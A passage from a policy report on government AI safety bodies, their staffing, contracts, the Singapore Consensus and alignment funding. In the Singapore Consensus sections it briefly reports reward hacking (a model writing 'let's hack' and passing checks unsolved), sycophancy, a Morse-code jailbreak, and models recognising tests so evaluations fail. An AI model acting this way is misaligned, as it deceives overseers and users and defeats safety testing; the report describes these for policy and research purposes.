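The rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Since then, companies have had to comply with its requests for information and, where necessary, access to models. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had said they would have to earlier in 2026, when a member of the European Parliament asked a question following news about Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to the model, but the Commission no longer has to rely on such offers. Korea's institute still has to persuade companies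 to let it test models before release.

The Office's test results can thus become evidence in a legal case, which affects how its staff need to design tests. A company facing a fine could challenge a result that depends on an arbitrary setting or an unreliable AI grader, both of which caused problems in the Network's joint exercises.

### How many people work on safety?

Estimates of the AI Office's staff vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The European Commission puts the total at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and administrative staff as well as technologists. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* that Virkkunen gave a figure of more than 140, with over 40 in the AI Safety unit. Most of that unit's staff have a technical background, especially in cybersecurity. Both totals are minimums,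 and they are compatible if the Office was growing.

J-AISI's figure of about 60 for the AI Office is harder to explain, because it is less than half of either total but well above Virkkunen's figure for the safety unit. J-AISI gives no basis for it, and it may be an old count. The best comparison of technical capacity is between the safety unit's 40 or so staff and J-AISI's 30. These numbers were fairly close in early 2026, though J-AISI's 30 also include people who coordinate policy and work with industry.

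### What €9.08 million buys

In 2025 the AI Office invited bids, in six lots, for technical help with its enforcement work. The contracts were worth up to €9,080,000 in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

| Lot | Subject | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million |
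| 3 | Loss of control, for example over models that deceive people or act on their own | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software and cloud support for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025) sets out similar tasks for each of the first five lots. Contractors first hold workshops with the Office to produce a risk model, an account of how an AI model could lead to a particular harm. For biological weapons, they might work out which steps an attacker would find hardest and whether a chatbot could help with them. They then agree on thresholds for how much risk is too much, build new tests, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure for assessing the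 results and brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards.

The Office can order more complex studies when it needs them, including red-teaming and studies of "uplift", which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with an AI model's help than without it.

A group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, with three other organisations as subcontractors, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. SecureBio will supply existing biology tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones to fill gaps, and compare models' scores with those of human experts (SecureBio, 2026). A score of 60%, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how a trained virologist would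 do.

The consultancy Technopolis won the sociotechnical lot with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. According to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026), the work runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028 and includes a "technical compliance toolkit". The CBRN contract also lasts three years. If the other lots last as long, the Office is spending about €3 million a year on all six lots.

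FAR.AI calls its contract "technical safety research", and some of it is, since designing a good uplift study or measuring how well experts do on a test can produce new knowledge about evaluation. But the Office is buying a service. It chose the risks and listed what the contractors must deliver, whereas a research grant usually gives researchers more freedom to choose their questions and methods. The new tests will also be private to the Commission. That makes sense for an enforcer, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them, but it prevents other researchers from checking the tests or building on them.

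Contractors on the loss-of-control lot have to model and test for the risk of deceptive models that act on their own, a central concern of alignment research. Their list of tasks doesn't require them to find a way of training models that don't deceive, which is the clearest example of what the money does not cover. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). That programme mainly supports the use of digital technology, while the EU's main research programme is Horizon Europe.

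### The Office's own research, and its other job

The AI Office's staff also do some evaluation science themselves. In February 2026, nine of them published a paper in *Science* with two colleagues from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. They examined how evaluations can give useful information about risk without overburdening developers, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). The Office faces this question when it has to judge whether a company has tested its model enough. The paper grew out of a workshop the Office held in April 2025, but the Commission notes that its authors wrote in a personal capacity.

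Safety is only part of the Office's work. Its six units include one for "Excellence in AI and Robotics", one for AI in health and one for innovation policy, as well as units for safety and regulation. Much of what it promotes is meant to help Europeans build and use AI. GenAI4EU, for example, supports new applications of generative AI in 14 industries and the public sector, and the Apply AI Strategy encourages smaller companies to adopt AI. Spending on such programmes may count as support for AI research or innovation, but it should count as AI safety spending only if the particular project has that purpose.

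## What research does the Singapore Consensus call for, and who covers it?

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities in AI safety. Over 100 researchers, AI company employees and officials from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in Singapore in April 2025, and Singapore's institute published it that May. It covers far more than testing, including research on building safer models. The Japanese, Singaporean, Korean and EU bodies all do some of the recommended work on testing, but much less of the research on building safer models.

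### Who wrote it?

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) report in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that eight academics, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, prepared a draft. The eight drew on the International AI Safety Report and on the research agendas of companies and public bodies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute. Everyone at the conference could comment, in writing or in person, and the organisers revised the draft several times. IMDA helped coordinate the writing.

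Staff from J-AISI, the Singaporean and Korean institutes and the EU AI Office took part in the Singapore Consensus only as individuals, so it binds no government or institute. It also provides no research funding. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes it as "a living document", and the institute still invites researchers' views.

### Risk assessment, development and control

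Song and colleagues divide the field into three areas. One of these, risk assessment, means working out how severe and how likely a possible harm is. One open problem is measurement, because a model's score may reflect a quirk of the test or may not predict how the model behaves in real use. For abstract traits such as deception, it is hard to know whether a test measures the right thing.

Another problem is finding abilities that a model doesn't readily show. One model consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release. Current tests can't rule out that a model has a particular dangerous ability. A third problem is how to let outside testers examine a model without being able to copy it, and without its developer knowing which tests they ran.

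The second area, development, includes most alignment research. It starts with specification, which means defining what a system should do. Developers often reward a rough stand-in for what they want, and the model learns to exploit the difference. A chatbot trained to win users' approval can learn to pander to their opinions. One model wrote "let's hack" while working on programming problems, then found solutions that passed the automatic checks without solving the problems.

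Developers also need safeguards that survive tampering. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, and a few dozen training steps on harmful data can be enough to undo its safeguards. Other researchers want mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. Such a proof applies only if its assumptions are true, and nobody can yet use one to give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most capable models.

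The third area, control, covers research on monitoring AI systems after release and intervening when they go wrong.

### Why would rivals share safety research?

Song and colleagues argue that competitors share an interest in some of this research. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. Similarly, no AI company or country benefits from an accident that harms people and turns the public against the technology. A company that finds its new model could help criminals might want to warn its rivals so they can guard against the same risk. Song and colleagues accept that some research is too sensitive to share, such as methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities.

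The argument works best for warnings and risk thresholds, which reveal little about how to build a better product, and is weaker for training methods. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also made chatbots more helpful. A company may prefer to keep a discovery like that to itself.

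### The 2026 update

A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries, and the organisers updated the document in July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says it is "not a policy document", but adds a note on what the research could mean for policy. Staff from the Japanese, Korean, British and EU bodies contributed again.

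The main change is a fourth area, societal resilience, which had been a small part of the control area. It means preparing for the failures and misuse that safeguards don't prevent, for example by patching vulnerable software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area because misuse and malfunctions had grown despite efforts at prevention. They also published a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs.

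The update also describes how some models can tell when they are being tested, which is a new problem for evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests models for outside developers, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked on being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

Bengio and colleagues consider the science on AI-made images of child sexual abuse fairly mature and see standards and adoption as the bigger obstacles. Standards work of the kind J-AISI does could be more useful there than another research programme.

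### What the four bodies cover

Judging by their published work, the four bodies cover the areas very unevenly.

| Area | Work by the four bodies | Mostly left to others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Singapore and Korea test models and agents; Japan writes guides and offers a testing tool; the EU pays contractors for risk models and tests | Large field studies of AI's effects on society |
| Development | Singapore funds some projects on robustness and hallucination; Korea has a research section with vaguely worded tasks | Specification, mathematical proof and most alignment research |
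| Control | Little published work | Most of the area; in Japan, a ministry leads support for it |
| Societal resilience | Japan advises on responding to incidents; Korea plans a website for reporting harm; Singapore funds work on tracing AI-made content | Defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks |

The institutes do most in risk assessment. This fits the way governments designed the first ones. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that evaluations were central to the British, American and Japanese institutes. The Network lists research as a priority in its mission statement, but its joint projects have been tests. Singapore's institute also ran a red-teaming challenge in 2026, in which participants from 14 countries tried to make AI apps leak data in English and regional languages. According to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore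 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the apps' protections were inconsistent and were inadequate across languages.

AI companies do a lot of the research on development, but they concentrate on a few topics. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback and 24% were about understanding models' internal workings. Only three papers in total dealt with the topics that Delaney and colleagues thought companies had least reason to pursue:

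- Safety by design, which aims to build systems that are safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs (two papers).
- "Model organisms", or models that researchers deliberately give a flaw such as deceptiveness, to see whether safety methods work on it (one paper).
- Multi-agent safety, which studies the risks when AI systems interact (none).

The count is now old and leaves out unpublished work. But Delaney and colleagues also considered how each topic might help a company's reputation, products or regulatory compliance, and they didn't expect companies' incentives to work on these three topics to improve much. They thought progress might be slow without support from governments, philanthropists or universities.

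Some public money goes to these topics. ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, supports specialists in formal verification through its Safeguarded AI programme, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

### Britain's Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and funds alignment research. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a group of governments, companies and philanthropists. In the UK government's announcement, Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time".

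The institute announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, when the total had reached £27 million. It had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The institute could also offer researchers computing power and advice from its alignment team.

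The projects go beyond testing. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is designing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how an AI system adapts to its users over time, and what it should remember or forget. A Stanford team is working on a training method with more predictable results, which might make models easier to steer towards safe behaviour.

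The Canadian and Australian institutes are among the backers of the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, whose list of funders does not include the Japanese, Singaporean or Korean institutes or the EU AI Office.

It is unclear whether the project will continue on this scale. The institute had said a second round would open in summer 2026, but by August applications were closed and it called a similar programme that year "unlikely". It still expected to run other academic grants. Its existing schemes include a Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, and 20 grants for research on the risks of AI in systems such as hospitals and energy grids, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

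Irving and some of the AI Security Institute's alignment researchers have left to start a non-profit, Resolution. The institute still has an alignment group and was recruiting for it in October 2026, according to its *Current openings* page.

### Should other institutes fund alignment research?

One argument against institutes funding research is that technical staff are scarce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call them the British institute's "most critical asset" and advise it not to become a research funder. Grants take up staff time. For the Alignment Project, the institute's staff assessed every application and then helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. Korea's institute, with six technical evaluators, could hardly do the same. But an institute can help choose research topics without running the grants. Cavanaugh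 and Camilleri suggest that the British institute do this with ARIA on underdeveloped subjects such as ways to verify what AI agents have done.

A second concern, which Araujo and colleagues attribute to critics, is that close ties with industry could make institutes less impartial. The Alignment Project gives some grounds for this worry, since OpenAI contributed £5.6 million and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the full proposals, which offers some protection. Giving up grants wouldn't make the institute independent, though, because it also relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. It took 17 days to restore access.

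Governments also have particular reason to do evaluations themselves. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the US government needs a strong capacity to judge whether malicious people could use frontier models to cause a catastrophe, and that it would have to rebuild this capacity elsewhere if it closed its institute. A LessWrong post, *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, objects that evaluations depend on rules that stop companies from developing or releasing dangerous models. This objection is stronger in Japan, Singapore and Korea than in the EU, where the Commission can act on the results.

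The main argument for funding alignment research is that testers can find a fault without knowing how to fix it. The AI Security Institute also warns that methods which work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Better tests wouldn't solve either problem. But new alignment methods will do little good if developers don't adopt them. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

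Private companies may also leave important ideas unexplored. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving, who worked at DeepMind before joining the British institute, writes that safety teams in AI companies tend to choose from "a fairly narrow space of available strategies". He blames groupthink and companies' preference for work that needs their own models and computers. Irving has a stake in this argument because his new organisation does the kind of research he considers neglected, but the count by Delaney and colleagues supports him on some topics.

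Philanthropy, like government funding, is an alternative to company money. Resolution has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, roughly four times the Alignment Project's total. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs. No institute has matched this scale of funding for alignment research, but philanthropists choose what to support, and Resolution began with a single funder.

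A government can also encourage neglected research without awarding grants. The *Expert Survey* (2025) on research priorities in AI reliability and security suggests tax incentives, cheaper access to computing power, and telling other funders where the gaps are. Even an institute as small as Korea's could do the last of these.
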